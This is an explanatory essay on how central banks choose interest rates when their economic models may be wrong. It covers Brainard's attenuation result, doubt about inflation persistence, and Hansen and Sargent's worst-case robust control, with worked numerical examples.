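# What robust control in central banking teaches about deciding under model doubt

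## Setting interest rates with a model that may be wrong

Robust control is a method for choosing a policy when the model behind the choice may be wrong. Engineers developed it for machines, and since the late 1990s economists have worked out how it would apply to central banks, which set a country's short-term interest rate and are responsible for controlling inflation. A central bank can't test its decisions on a separate economy first, and they take a year or more to have their full effect, so it needs a model to predict what they will do. Its staff know that the model is partly wrong, but not where. Robust control calls a model used in this way a reference model, and guards against the worst that could happen if the truth lay anywhere within a set distance of it.

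Like a central bank, a company deciding whether to release a powerful AI system, or an agency deciding whether to allow it, relies on models it doesn't fully trust. Central banks have made decisions this way several times a year for decades, and they publish their reasons.

### From the policy rate to prices

A central bank directly sets only a narrow part of the interest rates in an economy. In Britain, it sets Bank Rate, the interest that the Bank of England pays on money that commercial banks leave with it overnight. Banks have no reason to lend to each other for less, so Bank Rate puts a floor under overnight lending rates. But households and firms borrow for years, at rates that depend on where lenders expect Bank Rate to go. *About a rate of (general) interest* (Burr and Willems, 2024) reports that between December 2021 and June 2022, Bank Rate rose by just under one percentage point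 and longer-term yields by nearly 1.7, partly because markets expected the Bank to keep raising it, as it had when inflation climbed before.

Higher interest rates then affect spending. More expensive loans discourage investment and large purchases. Existing borrowers pay more and savers earn more, but the effects on spending do not cancel out. In surveys, British borrowers cut their spending by £50 for every £100 of extra mortgage payments, while savers are less likely to spend what they gain. House and share prices tend to fall. Sterling tends to rise, which makes imports cheaper and exports harder to sell. Most of these effects depend on the real interest rate, which is the stated rate minus expected inflation. A savings account that pays 2% gives people little reason to save if they expect prices to rise by 5%.

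If firms changed their prices continuously, all this would move prices and nothing else. They don't. Before the pandemic only about a fifth of UK prices changed in a given month, and employers typically reset wages once a year, so a fall in spending shows up in production and jobs as well. The output gap measures that effect: it is the difference between what an economy produces and its potential, the amount it could produce without strain. The Phillips curve links the gap to inflation. Levin and Williams (2003), in *Robust Monetary Policy with Competing Reference Models*, work with three rival models of the US economy, and in one of them the curve reads

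inflation now = 0.99 × inflation expected next quarter + 0.096 × output gap + a random shock

In the forward-looking model, an extra point on the output gap directly adds about a tenth of a point to inflation, while a rise in expected inflation raises inflation almost one for one. Another of their models replaces expected inflation with inflation over the last four quarters. This difference matters a good deal for policy because it determines inflation persistence, or how slowly inflation returns to normal after a shock. The backward-looking equation has a lot of persistence built in, while any persistence in the forward-looking one comes only from the shocks themselves.

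Data have not yet settled the matter, and Vansteenberghe (2026) explains why in *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule*. A central bank that does its job well offsets surges in demand before they reach prices, which removes from the data the link between demand and inflation that the bank relies on. Vansteenberghe takes an example from McLeay and Tenreyro in which the bank sets policy optimally. A plain regression of inflation on the output gap then gives a slope of −1/6, although the true slope is positive, and more years of good policy would not correct the estimate.

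Changes in interest rates also take time to work. The Bank of Canada's *Understanding how monetary policy works* (2021) explains that the exchange rate may respond at once, but spending takes longer and inflation longer still. The ECB's *Transmission mechanism of monetary policy* calls the lags "long, variable and uncertain". An older guide, the Bank of England's *The transmission mechanism of monetary policy*, put the fullest effect on output at around one year and on inflation at around two. Mann (2023), a member of the committee that sets Bank Rate, said in her speech *Expectations, lags, and the transmission of monetary policy* that the usual figure of 18 to 24 months was "a sort of folk wisdom" and that recent years had given her reason to re-examine it.

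In the estimates for 1997–2019 that Burr and Willems report, prices even respond faster than output. A surprise rise of one percentage point lowered the price level by 0.3%, peaking after one year, and lowered GDP by about 1.3%, peaking after about two. Across the British studies they collect, the peak effect ranges from 0.3% to 1.0% on prices and from 0.5% to 1.4% on output. All of these estimates may be too large. For *The overstated effects of conventional monetary policy on output and prices*, Enzinger, Gechert and colleagues gathered 146,463 estimates from 409 studies and found strong evidence of publication bias, meaning that results with the expected sign are more likely to be published. Correcting for it cut the estimated effects by half or more. A rate-setting committee can therefore misjudge how strongly its rate changes work by a factor of two or three, even if it is right about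 where the economy is heading.

### Expectations, promises and rules

Firms that change their prices every six months and workers who negotiate pay once a year have to consider how high inflation will be next year. They charge and demand more now if they expect high inflation to last, which helps keep it high. But if they trust the central bank to bring inflation down, it can fall somewhat before output or employment weakens. Burr and Willems credit the rate rises of 2021–2023 with helping to keep British expectations close to the 2% target, even when inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022.

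That trust is the bank's credibility, the degree to which the public expects it to do what it says. Credibility depends partly on whether the bank acts under commitment, binding itself to a rule in advance, or under discretion, choosing afresh each time. Suppose a bank promises high interest rates to calm wage demands. Once employers and workers have signed moderate contracts because of the promise, the bank has a reason to break it and avoid the loss of output that high rates would cause. A bank with discretion is free to do so, and workers who expect this will not moderate their demands in the first place.

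A bank that wants to commit needs a rule it can state. The best-known is John Taylor's, from 1993:

interest rate = 2 + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

With inflation at 2% and no output gap, the formula gives a rate of 4%. If inflation rises to 4%, the formula gives 7%. The rate rises by three points while inflation rises by two, so the real interest rate goes up and spending cools. Vansteenberghe recounts that Taylor picked round numbers, compared the result with what the US Federal Reserve had done from 1987 to 1992, and said explicitly that he was not offering a formula to follow mechanically. Researchers now use "Taylor-type rule" for any formula that sets the rate from inflation and the output gap. Many of these rules also include the previous quarter's rate, so that the bank moves in smaller steps.

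### Keeping score

Comparing two such rules takes a score. A loss function is a formula that scores outcomes by how far inflation, output and interest-rate changes stray from what the bank wants. Levin and Williams use the standard one:

L = Var(inflation) + λ Var(output gap) + φ Var(rate change)

Var stands for variance, the average squared distance of a quantity from its own mean over a long run. Squaring makes a two-point deviation count four times as much as a one-point deviation. The formula assumes that inflation is right on average and penalises only the movement around that average. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much variance in the output gap counts relative to the same variance in inflation, and φ (phi) does the same for quarter-to-quarter changes in the interest rate. Mervyn King, later governor of the Bank of England, called a policymaker whose λ is zero an "inflation nutter".

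Economists do not agree on the weights. In principle one can derive λ from the welfare of households, but Levin and Williams point out that the result is near 0.01 if firms' price and wage contracts last for random lengths of time, and near 1 if they last for fixed lengths. Because a technical detail of the model can change λ a hundredfold, doubt about the model affects the score as well as the forecast.

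The third term has its critics too. Its defenders cite fragile financial markets, policymakers' dislike of reversing themselves, and the effective lower bound, the level near zero below which a central bank cannot usefully cut its rate. The term also has a practical use in limiting the size of rate changes. When Levin and Williams set φ as low as 0.01, the best policies produced quarterly rate changes with a variance of at least 16, or a typical move of four percentage points or more every quarter, whereas real committees mostly move by a quarter or half a point at a meeting.

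### Risk and ambiguity

A loss function measures how bad an outcome is but not how likely it is. Economists call uncertainty "risk" when the decision-maker has probabilities worth trusting, as a car insurer does, and "ambiguity" when nobody can attach trusted probabilities to it.

Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1961 that people treat known and unknown probabilities differently. The usual illustration has two urns. One holds 50 red balls and 50 black, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. A player names a colour, picks an urn, and wins a prize if a ball of that colour comes out. Many people prefer the first urn whichever colour they name. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can explain this, because they would have to think that red and black each have less than an even chance there, and the two chances must add up to one. Barlevy (2010), in *Robustness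 and Macroeconomic Policy*, notes that experiments from 1964 onwards found the same behaviour.

A central bank's uncertainty about which model is right is like a draw from the urn with unknown contents. The bank can count how often shocks of a given size occurred in the past, but it has no similar record for estimating how likely the forward-looking Phillips curve is to be the right model.

### Four ways to choose

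Suppose inflation has just jumped. The jump may fade by itself or persist, and the committee can hold its rate, raise it a little or raise it a lot. The losses in the first two columns below are invented. The other columns are calculated from them, using a 20% chance of persistence where a probability is needed.

| Action | Loss if inflation fades | Loss if it persists | Expected loss | Worst loss | Largest regret | Half expected, half worst |
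|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 0 | 10 | **2** | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| Small rise | 2 | 7 | 3 | 7 | **2** | **5** |
| Large rise | 6 | 5 | 5.8 | **6** | 6 | 5.9 |

A Bayesian policy is the one with the lowest expected loss, given probabilities for the models. At a 20% chance of persistence, holding has an expected loss of 2, because the loss is 10 with persistence and zero without it. That is the lowest of the three options, so a Bayesian committee holds. Holding would remain best up to a 40% chance of persistence. The small rise is best from there to two thirds, and the large rise is best above two thirds.

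The minimax policy is the one whose worst loss across the models is smallest. Abraham Wald proposed this criterion in 1950 for cases where no probabilities exist or nobody knows them. Here it selects the large rise, whose loss is at most 6. The worst case depends on the action. It is persistent inflation if the committee holds rates, and an overreaction if it raises them sharply.

Leonard Savage objected in 1951 that minimax was too pessimistic. He proposed minimax regret, which means choosing the policy whose largest regret is smallest. A policy's regret in a model is how much more it loses than the best policy for that model. If inflation fades, the best policy is to hold, at a loss of 0; if it persists, the best is the large rise, at a loss of 5. The small rise has a regret of 2 either way, so the committee prefers it to holding, whose largest regret is 5, and to the large rise, whose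 largest is 6. Awkwardly, adding an option the committee would not choose can change its decision. Suppose it could also make an emergency rise that loses 12 if inflation fades and nothing if it persists. The smallest possible loss if inflation persists is now 0, so the small rise's largest regret grows to 7 while the large rise's stays at 6. The committee switches to the large rise, even though it still rejects the emergency rise, whose largest regret is 12.

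A committee might also partly trust its 20% estimate and partly worry about the worst case. If it weights the expected loss and the worst loss equally, the small rise again comes out best, with an average of 5 against 5.9 and 6 for the other two options. The small rise stays best for any weight on the worst loss between about 25% and 74%.

This mixture has a formal basis in the version of worst-case choice under ambiguity that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published in 1989. Economists usually call it the maxmin criterion because it works with gains instead of losses. The decision-maker holds a set of probability distributions, judges each action by its worst expected result across the set, and takes the action for which that result is best. If the chance of persistence in the table can be anywhere from 10% to 60%, the worst expected losses are 6, 5 and 5.9, as shown in the last column.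 The criterion gives the Bayesian choice when the range is a single number and Wald's minimax when it runs from zero to 100%.

Economists disagree about which of these a committee should use. Christopher Sims favors the Bayesian approach. Choosing by the worst case can violate the sure-thing principle, which says that if someone would prefer A to B after learning that an event had happened, and also after learning that it had not, they should prefer A before they know. People who violate it can, in theory, accept a series of bets that is almost sure to lose them money. Sims still thinks the worst-case answer is useful as a check on one's own beliefs. In the example, a committee drawn to the large rise could ask itself whether it believes persistence is at least two-thirds likely.

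Barlevy replies that someone who has heard about the losing bets and still prefers to guard against the worst has made no provable error. He finds the case for doing so inconclusive too. Gilboa and Schmeidler showed that a person whose preferences meet certain conditions will choose as if by the maxmin criterion, which shows that the criterion is coherent but gives nobody a reason to adopt it. In his view, no criterion is inherently correct when there are no trusted probabilities. That seems right as far as logic goes, but a public body still has to explain to the public why it chose the criterion it did.

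### From engineering to central banks

Robust control in the strict sense is a minimax method that guards against all models within a set distance of one reference model. It came from control engineering. The designer of an autopilot, for example, works from equations that only approximate the aircraft and wants controls that still work if the approximation is off. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted the mathematics to economic policy and set it out in a 2008 book. They start from a single model, consider distortions of it that would be hard to detect in the available data, and look for the rule that performs best under the most damaging one.

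Several early applications of robust control implied that central banks should react more strongly to news than they would if they trusted the model. This conflicted with William Brainard's 1967 result, popular with policymakers, that uncertainty about how strongly a policy affects the economy calls for a smaller policy change. Barlevy thinks this conflict may help explain the "tepid response" to robust control in some monetary policy circles.

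Formal robust control has mostly been used to advise policymakers, through research papers and staff analysis. Central banks' own practice is looser. They run different kinds of models side by side. According to Bobasu, Ciccarelli and colleagues (2025), euro-area central banks combine models that derive everything from the choices of households and firms with larger models that fit the data better but are less internally consistent. Central bankers also talk about insurance. Alan Greenspan, as chair of the Federal Reserve, described his approach as risk management, which to central bankers means taking account of unlikely but damaging outcomes as well as the forecast when setting policy. Policymakers in New Zealand have spoken of "least regrets". The phrase resembles Savage's criterion, minimax regret, which according to Barlevy's 2010 survey of the field had not been used in macroeconomics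 at all.

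## When doubt calls for a smaller step

When central bankers give a reason for moving slowly, it is often the one in William Brainard's *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy* (1967). The argument takes a few lines of algebra. Suppose inflation is y points above target and a committee can raise its interest rate by a step x. Each point of the step lowers inflation by an amount a, so the miss that remains is y − ax. The committee doesn't know a. It knows that a has an average of ā and a variance of σ², and it wants the smallest expected squared miss:

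expected loss = (y − āx)² + σ²x²

The first term comes from the miss that the committee expects to be left with. The second is variance that the step itself creates, because any error about a gets multiplied by x. The loss is smallest where its slope is zero, that is, where −2ā(y − āx) + 2σ²x = 0, and solving for x gives

x = āy / (ā² + σ²)

If the effect averages 1 with a variance of 0.25, and the overshoot is 2 points, the formula gives a step of 1.6. A committee certain that the effect was 1 would take a step of 2.

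| Step | Squared average miss | Variance from the step | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 1.6 | 0.16 | 0.64 | **0.80** |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.4 | 0.16 | 1.44 | 1.60 |

Steps of 1.6 and 2.4 both miss the target by 0.4 on average, in opposite directions, but the larger step creates more than twice the variance. So the committee errs on the small side and responds less than it would if it knew the model was right, which economists call attenuation.

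How much smaller the step should be depends on the ratio of the effect's standard deviation to its average. When that ratio is one half, as here, the committee takes 80% of the full step. When it is one, the committee takes 50%, and the formula never gives zero. With realistic doubts the reduction is fairly modest. In the British studies from the previous section, a one-point rate rise lowers prices by between 0.3% and 1.0%. A committee that thought every value in that range equally likely would take 91% of the full step. If it gave even odds to the effect being as estimated or half as strong, it would take 90%. The San Francisco Fed's *A Defense of Moderation in Monetary Policy* also concludes that "uncertainty does not imply inaction," using an estimated model in which the best policy still responds strongly to shocks.

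A committee that attenuates its response will also tend to move in stages. After a step of 1.6 it expects a gap of 0.4 to remain, so it adds 0.32 at the next meeting and 0.06 at the one after. *Partial Adjustment As Optimal Response in a Dynamic Brainard Model* derives this sort of gradual adjustment as the best policy when the problem repeats over time. The Bank of England paper *Should uncertain monetary policy makers do less* (1999) distinguishes attenuation, a smaller response to a deviation from target, from gradualism, a response spread out over time. A bank that moves gradually can still make the full response in the end.

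### What the result depends on

Doubt calls for a smaller step only when it is about what the step will do. If the committee knows the effect but is unsure about next year's oil price, that uncertainty adds the same amount to the expected loss whatever the step, so the best step doesn't change. Economists call this certainty equivalence, meaning that the committee can act on its average forecast as if it were certain. *Monetary Policy, Uncertainty, and Communications* (Garga, Herbst and colleagues, 2025), a background paper for the Federal Reserve's 2025 review of its strategy, explains why the forecast has to be the average one. Central banks usually build their discussions around the most likely path for the economy. If there is also some chance of a recession and no matching chance of a boom, the average path is worse than the most likely one, and the committee should already be setting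 a lower rate than the most likely path calls for.

Brainard's formula also assumes that the effect of policy is unrelated to other shocks. Add a shock u to inflation, with an average of zero, and let c be its covariance with a, which is positive if policy tends to be strong when inflation comes in higher than forecast. The best step becomes

x = (āy + c) / (ā² + σ²)

With the numbers above, a covariance of 0.5 brings the step back up to 2, and 0.75 raises it to 2.2, more than the committee would choose if it had no doubts. The larger step is a hedge, because its effects tend to be strongest when inflation most needs lowering. A covariance of −0.5 cuts the step to 1.2. Nobody knows this covariance well, which is a reason not to read much into the exact size of any attenuation.

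The committee also needs probabilities. Barlevy reworks the problem for a minimax policymaker who knows only the range in which the effect lies. If the range runs from 0.5 to 1.5, the minimax step is 2, with no attenuation. That step leaves inflation 1 point too high if the effect is 0.5 and 1 point too low if it is 1.5, and any other step makes one of those misses bigger. A range that extends further on the strong side calls for a smaller step. But if the committee can't rule out that a rate rise would push inflation up, the minimax step is zero. The answer therefore changes abruptly, from 2 when the range is 0.01 to 1.99 to zero when it is −0.01 to 2.01. Barlevy sees "a certain tail-wagging-the-dog aspect" in choosing policy by such small differences in a single extreme case.

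### Doubt that calls for a larger step

Now suppose that the committee knows what its step will do but not how long inflation will last. The step removes x of the overshoot and leaves y − x, and a fraction ρ (rho) of what is left carries over into the next year. If ρ has an average of r and a variance of v, next year's expected squared overshoot is (r² + v)(y − x)². The variance now multiplies the gap that the committee leaves behind, where in Brainard's problem it multiplied the step. If the step also costs output, which the committee scores at λx², the best choice is

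x = (r² + v)y / (r² + v + λ)

If r and λ are 1 and the overshoot is 2, a committee that is sure about persistence takes a step of 1. If the variance of persistence is 0.25, as before, the step is 1.11. The step is larger because doubt about persistence makes any leftover inflation more dangerous.

Söderström (2002), in *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters*, found this in a fuller model, where doubt about persistence could call for a stronger response, while doubt about the other parameters weakened it. His result required a committee that cares about output as well as inflation. The formula suggests why. If λ is zero, the committee already removes the whole overshoot, and doubt can't make it do more. But Craine (1979), in *Optimal monetary policy with uncertainty*, had already found a tighter policy with only one target variable.

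In *Uncertainty About the Persistence of Inflation*, Pinkwart (2010) traces the disagreement to a seemingly harmless assumption. Söderström assumed that persistence was unrelated to the shocks when inflation is measured by its distance from target. Suppose inflation is 4%, the target is 2%, and persistence turns out 0.1 higher than expected. The surprise adds 0.2 points to next year's inflation if it applies to the 2 points above target, but 0.4 if inflation is measured from zero and it applies to all 4. Assuming independence under one measure therefore implies a correlation under the other. If the assumption holds for inflation measured from zero, the bank sets a higher rate even when inflation is on target and the output gap is zero. Pinkwart doesn't declare either version correct. The answer depends on the covariance between persistence and shocks, which can change, for instance when a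 bank raises its inflation target.

Tetlow (2018), in *The Monetary Policy Response to Uncertain Inflation Persistence*, illustrates the effect with a small model built at the Federal Reserve. Policymakers in the model believe that persistence lies between 0.76 and 1.00, with every value equally likely and an average of 0.88. At 1.00, a temporary shock raises inflation permanently unless policy responds. If they pick the best Taylor-type rule for 0.88 and the truth is 0.76, they do about as well as they would have with the right rule. If the truth is 1.00, their losses are far higher than the right rule would have produced. Because underestimating persistence does more harm than overestimating it by the same amount, the Bayesian policy is to act as if persistence were about 0.94, which means reacting more strongly to inflation. A minimax policymaker would act as if it were 1.00. Tetlow concludes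 that in monetary policy "sometimes the cautious response is a more aggressive response."

This is a toy model, and the finding doesn't always hold. *Optimal discretionary policy and uncertainty about inflation persistence* uses a model estimated for the euro area and finds that a stronger response may be best, depending on the central bank's goals. Garga and colleagues note that doubt about persistence also matters more the further inflation is from target, because the deviation that could persist is larger.

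A central bank can also do harm by waiting to find out how persistent inflation is. In *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Inflation Persistence*, Brandao-Marques, Meeks and Nguyen (2024) compare a European Central Bank that assumes high persistence from the start with one that assumes low persistence and corrects itself later. The bank that waits has to raise rates much more sharply once it learns that persistence is high, which can strain borrowers and financial markets. As of early 2023, a standard policy rule implied that the ECB's rate would peak at 3.7%, and guarding against high persistence would have added up to 0.6 percentage points. They judge that this precaution would do only modest harm if persistence turned out to be low. However, their comparison assumes that the bank would learn too late to adjust without greater harm.

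The effective lower bound creates another asymmetry. Suppose demand is on course today, and next year it will be either 2 points too strong or 2 points too weak, with even odds. The bank can fully offset the surge by raising rates, but it can offset only 1 point of the slump before its rate reaches the lower bound. If it does nothing now, it faces an even chance of a 1-point shortfall, an expected squared loss of 0.5. If it instead sets rates low enough to push demand a third of a point too high today, and this carries over into next year, the overshoot adds a loss of 0.11. But the possible shortfall shrinks to two thirds of a point, with an expected loss of 0.22, so the total falls to 0.33. The bank does better by setting a lower rate than its average forecast implies, even though the shocks are symmetric, so doubt calls for bigger cuts and slower rises when rates are near the lower bound.

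### How central bankers used the principle

The instinct for caution is older than Brainard's formula. Philip Jefferson, the Federal Reserve's vice chair, recalled in a speech (Federal Reserve, 2024) that Milton Friedman thought policymakers knew too little about lags to steer the economy at all. Friedman wanted them to let the money supply grow at a fixed percentage rate, regardless of inflation and output. Brainard's committee does respond to the data, but less than fully, which central banks found easier to accept. Alan Blinder, vice chair of the Federal Reserve in the mid-1990s, wrote that Brainard's result was never far from his mind in the job. Tetlow quotes his conclusion that "a little stodginess at the central bank is entirely appropriate."

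Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, used the principle in August 2018 to defend raising interest rates slowly. Nobody was sure how low unemployment could go before inflation picked up, or what interest rate would neither stimulate nor restrain the economy. He compared setting policy to giving a medicine of unknown strength, starting with a smaller dose. He also said that doing too little does more harm than doing too much in a severe crisis, particularly when interest rates are near their lower bound, and when inflation expectations are at risk of drifting. The medicine comparison alone makes his reading of the theory seem less careful than it was.

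In March 2019 Mario Draghi, then president of the ECB, said that in a dark room you move with tiny steps. In his case, the theory gives reasons for both larger and smaller steps. The ECB's deposit rate was already at −0.4%, and a bank near the floor for interest rates has reason to do more, sooner. But the ECB knew less about the effects of its remaining tools, and in Brainard's analysis that kind of doubt calls for smaller steps. According to the San Francisco Fed analysis, a bank with several tools should use the best-understood one to its limit before turning to the others.

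Daly (2023), speaking as president of the San Francisco Fed, said that gradualism is common because it suits many situations: doubt about the forecast, about how policy affects the economy, and about benchmarks such as the natural rate of unemployment, the rate an economy can sustain without pushing inflation up. Brainard's argument covers only doubt about how policy affects the economy. In his model, doubt about the forecast doesn't change how far policy should move. Daly also makes a case for patience, saying that gradualism means "having the confidence to say that we don't yet know." Waiting for information is a good reason to go slowly if the information will arrive soon and the problem won't grow in the meantime. In 2022, Isabel Schnabel of the ECB argued instead for forceful action.

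### Have central banks been too timid?

Rudebusch's *Is The Fed Too Timid?* (2001) compared two versions of the Taylor rule. One used coefficients estimated from the Federal Reserve's behaviour over the previous decade or two, which showed moderate reactions to inflation and output. The other used coefficients that were optimal in empirical models of the US economy, and these were often much larger. Rudebusch then tried to close the gap by adding uncertainty to the calculation and by varying the model and the policymaker's preferences. A later Bank of Canada paper, *Monetary Policy under Model and Data-Parameter Uncertainty*, starts from the same puzzle of why estimated US rules are much less aggressive than the ones that optimising models produce.

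Doubt about the data partly explains central banks' caution, and Rudebusch found that it weakened the best response. Early figures for the output gap are often wrong. Suppose the first estimate is 2 points, and past errors in such estimates have varied as much as true output gaps. The best guess is then a gap of 1. A bank that responds fully to its best guess will seem to be responding by half to anyone who compares its rate with the published figure. Since the best guess changes slowly as evidence builds up, the interest rate will too. Some economists would go further and drop the doubtful benchmarks. Money and Banking's *Living with uncertainty* describes a rule for how much to change the rate from its current level, which doesn't require knowing the right level. According to Garga and colleagues, rules of this kind do badly when the outlook changes quickly.

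Some explanations for small steps don't involve doubt about the model. Besides the worry about fragile financial markets, Garga and colleagues mention that smooth rate changes are easier to predict, which gives the bank more influence over longer-term interest rates. Economists also keep the penalty on rate changes because it makes their results look more like what the Federal Reserve did. That doesn't justify the Fed's small steps, since it assumes the behaviour that needs explaining. Small steps can also perpetuate themselves. A bank that has always moved by a quarter of a point has little evidence about what a two-point move would do, so by Brainard's own argument it should keep to quarter points.

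Whether slow rate changes do harm depends on where the economy goes next. Garga and colleagues ran the Federal Reserve's main model from a starting point of high inflation and low unemployment, using an "inertial" rule that gives the previous quarter's rate a weight of 0.85. Under this rule, the bank closes 15% of the gap to the rate it wants each quarter, and a little under half of it in a year. On the most likely path, unemployment swung less than under a rule without inertia, and inflation was much the same. When a recession hit, the inertial rule cut rates too slowly and unemployment rose further, so one could defend raising rates gradually but still object to cutting them gradually.

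The comparison of actual and ideal rules is also weaker than it looks. Vansteenberghe points out that estimating a central bank's response to inflation requires assumptions about the rest of the economy. He cites work by Sophocles Mavroeidis, who found that US data after 1979 are consistent with responses both stronger and weaker than one-for-one. The ideal rule is uncertain too, because it depends on the model and on the penalty on rate changes. Rudebusch's puzzle shows that the Federal Reserve moved less than many models recommended, but not that larger moves would have gone better.

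### Which doubt, and when caution has gone too far

Bauer, Berge and colleagues (2025), in *Accounting for Uncertainty and Risks in Monetary Policy*, sort a central bank's doubts into those about the state of the economy, its structure and the way people form expectations. These categories are too broad for choosing the size of a step. Doubts about the strength of policy and the persistence of inflation are both about structure, but the first calls for a smaller step and the second for a larger one. A more useful question is whether the doubt would still cause harm if the committee did nothing.

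| The committee doubts | If it does nothing | What the doubt calls for |
|---|---|---|
| How strongly its step will work | The doubt does no harm | A smaller step |
| Next year's shocks, equally likely up or down | The harm is the same as with any step | No change |
| Whether a reported figure is right | The harm depends on the true figure | A weaker response to that figure |
| How long inflation will last | The harm grows with the gap it leaves | A larger step |
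| Whether it will have room to cut later | A slump could leave it stuck at the floor | A lower rate now |

Real committees have several of these doubts at once, so they also need to compare the harm each error would do. Tetlow's exercise is a practical way to do that. The committee takes the policy that looks best, supposes the model is wrong in each direction, and sees which error does more damage. Anthony Santomero, then president of the Philadelphia Fed, made this comparison in a 2005 speech. He said that the case for gradualism rests on the belief that doing too much is more harmful than doing too little, but that a policymaker who consistently acts too late can do at least as much harm as one who overshoots.

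A bank can check whether its misses are consistent. An attenuating bank plans to leave part of the gap, so missing the target for a while doesn't prove that it is too cautious. Its forecasts should already allow for the part it leaves, so they should miss on both sides. If misses in either direction are equally likely and independent, six in a row on the same side will happen by chance about once in 32 tries. The count should use forecasts for periods that don't overlap, because one large shock can spoil several year-ahead forecasts at once. Brandao-Marques and colleagues expect this run of one-sided errors from a bank that underestimates persistence. Growing steps are another warning. In Brainard's problem the steps shrink, from 1.6 to 0.32 to 0.06, as the gap closes. If each step has to be larger than the last, and no new shock explains it, the gap is growing faster than the committee's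 caution allows for, and the committee should stop treating the strength of its own policy as its main uncertainty.

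## Computing a policy for the worst case

The committee in the previous section could say what it doubted, such as the strength of its policy or the persistence of inflation. Central bank staff often can't be so specific. For that case, Hansen and Sargent (2001), in *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory*, treat the choice of policy as a game between the bank and an imagined opponent who picks the errors in the bank's model.

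### The bank and its opponent

The bank starts from one reference model, which predicts next quarter's economy from this quarter's, the interest rate and some random shocks that average zero. The opponent tries to make the bank's loss as large as possible by shifting the average of those shocks away from zero. The shift can depend on everything that has happened so far. For example, if the opponent adds to inflation whenever inflation was high last quarter, high inflation lasts longer than the reference model predicts. Such shifts can also imitate the effects of a missing variable or a wrong lag.

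An opponent with no limits could do unlimited damage, so the method penalizes it by θ (theta) times the square of its shift. A high θ penalizes shifts heavily, which suits a bank that trusts its model. If θ is infinite, the opponent does nothing and the bank faces its ordinary problem. For any finite θ, the bank looks for the policy with the smallest loss after the opponent's best reply. Cateau (2006), in *Guarding Against Large Policy Errors under Model Uncertainty*, a Bank of Canada study, calls the opponent a metaphor for the policymaker's caution.

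Solving the game takes little more work than solving the ordinary problem if the model is linear and the loss is a sum of squares. Dennis (2006), in *Robust Control with Commitment*, treats the opponent's shift as a second policy instrument whose penalty enters the loss with a minus sign. Standard methods then give the bank's rule and the opponent's reply together. Staff can put the rule into the undistorted reference model to see how the economy would behave if that model were correct.

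### A one-period example

Suppose the forecast puts inflation s points above target. A step of x in the interest rate lowers inflation by x points and costs x² in lost output. The opponent can add w points to inflation. The bank chooses x to minimise, and the opponent chooses w to maximise,

(s − x + w)² + x² − θw²

For any given step, the opponent's best shift is where the slope with respect to w is zero: 2(s − x + w) − 2θw = 0. This gives w = (s − x)/(θ − 1), so the opponent does more harm the more of the overshoot the bank leaves in place. Substituting that reply into the formula leaves the bank to minimise

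k(s − x)² + x², where k = θ/(θ − 1)

and the solution is x = ks/(1 + k). Doubt has the same effect as a heavier weight on missing the inflation target. Without doubt k is 1, and the bank removes half the overshoot. At θ = 2, k is 2 and the bank removes two thirds of it.

The table shows the results for an overshoot of 2 points. The losses exclude the opponent's penalty, which is neither a loss nor a gain to the bank.

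| θ | Step | Opponent's shift | Loss if the reference model is right | Loss with the shift | Loss from a step of 1 with the same shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.11 | 0.22 | 2.02 | 2.47 | 2.49 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2.22 | 3.56 | 3.78 |
| 1.25 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 2.89 | 5.56 | 6.44 |
| 1.05 | 1.91 | 1.82 | 3.65 | 7.29 | 8.94 |

At θ = 2, the larger step raises the bank's loss by 0.22 if the reference model is right and lowers it by 0.22 if inflation shifts by the full 0.67. It reduces the loss if the true shift is more than 0.33, half of what the opponent chose. A bank that fully trusted its model would take the same step of 1.33 if its forecast were 2.67 instead of 2. Staff who think a forecast of 2.67 is not credible have reason to think that θ is too low.

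As θ falls towards 1, k grows without limit. The step approaches 2, which removes the whole overshoot regardless of the effect on output, and the opponent's shift also approaches 2. Below 1, a bigger shift adds more to the squared miss than to the penalty, so the opponent can make the loss infinite whatever the bank does, and no policy is better than any other. Larger models also have a lowest workable θ, but it differs from model to model. A θ of 2 may therefore represent mild doubt in one model and extreme doubt in another, so the bank needs another way to decide how much doubt is reasonable.

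### Measuring the distance between models

Hansen and Sargent measure the opponent's distortion by its relative entropy. If the reference model gives an outcome z the probability p(z), and the distorted model gives it q(z), then

relative entropy = sum over all outcomes of q(z) × log[q(z)/p(z)]

with an integral in place of the sum when outcomes are continuous. The logarithm is the evidence that one observation provides for the distorted model over the reference model. It is positive for outcomes that the distorted model makes more likely and negative for the others. Relative entropy is the average of this evidence when the distorted model is true. It is zero if the two models agree, and it grows as they become easier to tell apart.

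If the reference model treats a coin as fair but it lands heads 60% of the time, the relative entropy is 0.6 × log(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.5), or about 0.02 per toss. For a bell-shaped shock with a standard deviation of 1, moving the average by w gives a relative entropy of w²/2, which is why the penalty in the game is on w². A shift of 0.2 also gives 0.02, so it is about as hard to detect in a series of shocks as the coin's bias is in the same number of tosses.

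Relative entropy is infinite if the distorted model gives positive probability to an event that the reference model rules out. The opponent can therefore never choose such a distortion, so robust control gives no protection against these events.

A bank can also limit total entropy instead of penalizing it. Under fairly general conditions, each limit corresponds to some θ that leads to the same policy. In the one-period example, limiting the opponent's shift in inflation to 0.67 points again leads the bank to a step of 1.33. The two versions differ when the overshoot changes. If it doubles to 4, the opponent's shift doubles to 1.33 under a fixed θ of 2 but stays at 0.67 under a fixed limit.

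### How much doubt is reasonable?

The bank's economists would probably have found a large distortion in past data, so the bank can consider only models that the data can't easily rule out. The usual measure of how hard two models are to tell apart is the detection-error probability, the chance of picking the wrong one after a statistical test on the available data.

In the calculation Cateau describes, staff first work out the bank's rule and the opponent's reply for a given θ. They then simulate many data sets of the same length as the real one, some from the reference model and some from the distorted one, and check which model fits each data set better. The detection-error probability is the average of two error rates: how often the distorted model fits better when the reference model produced the data, and how often the reverse happens. Staff repeat this for other values of θ until they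 reach the probability they want. With no distortion, the two models are identical and the probability is 50%, the same as guessing.
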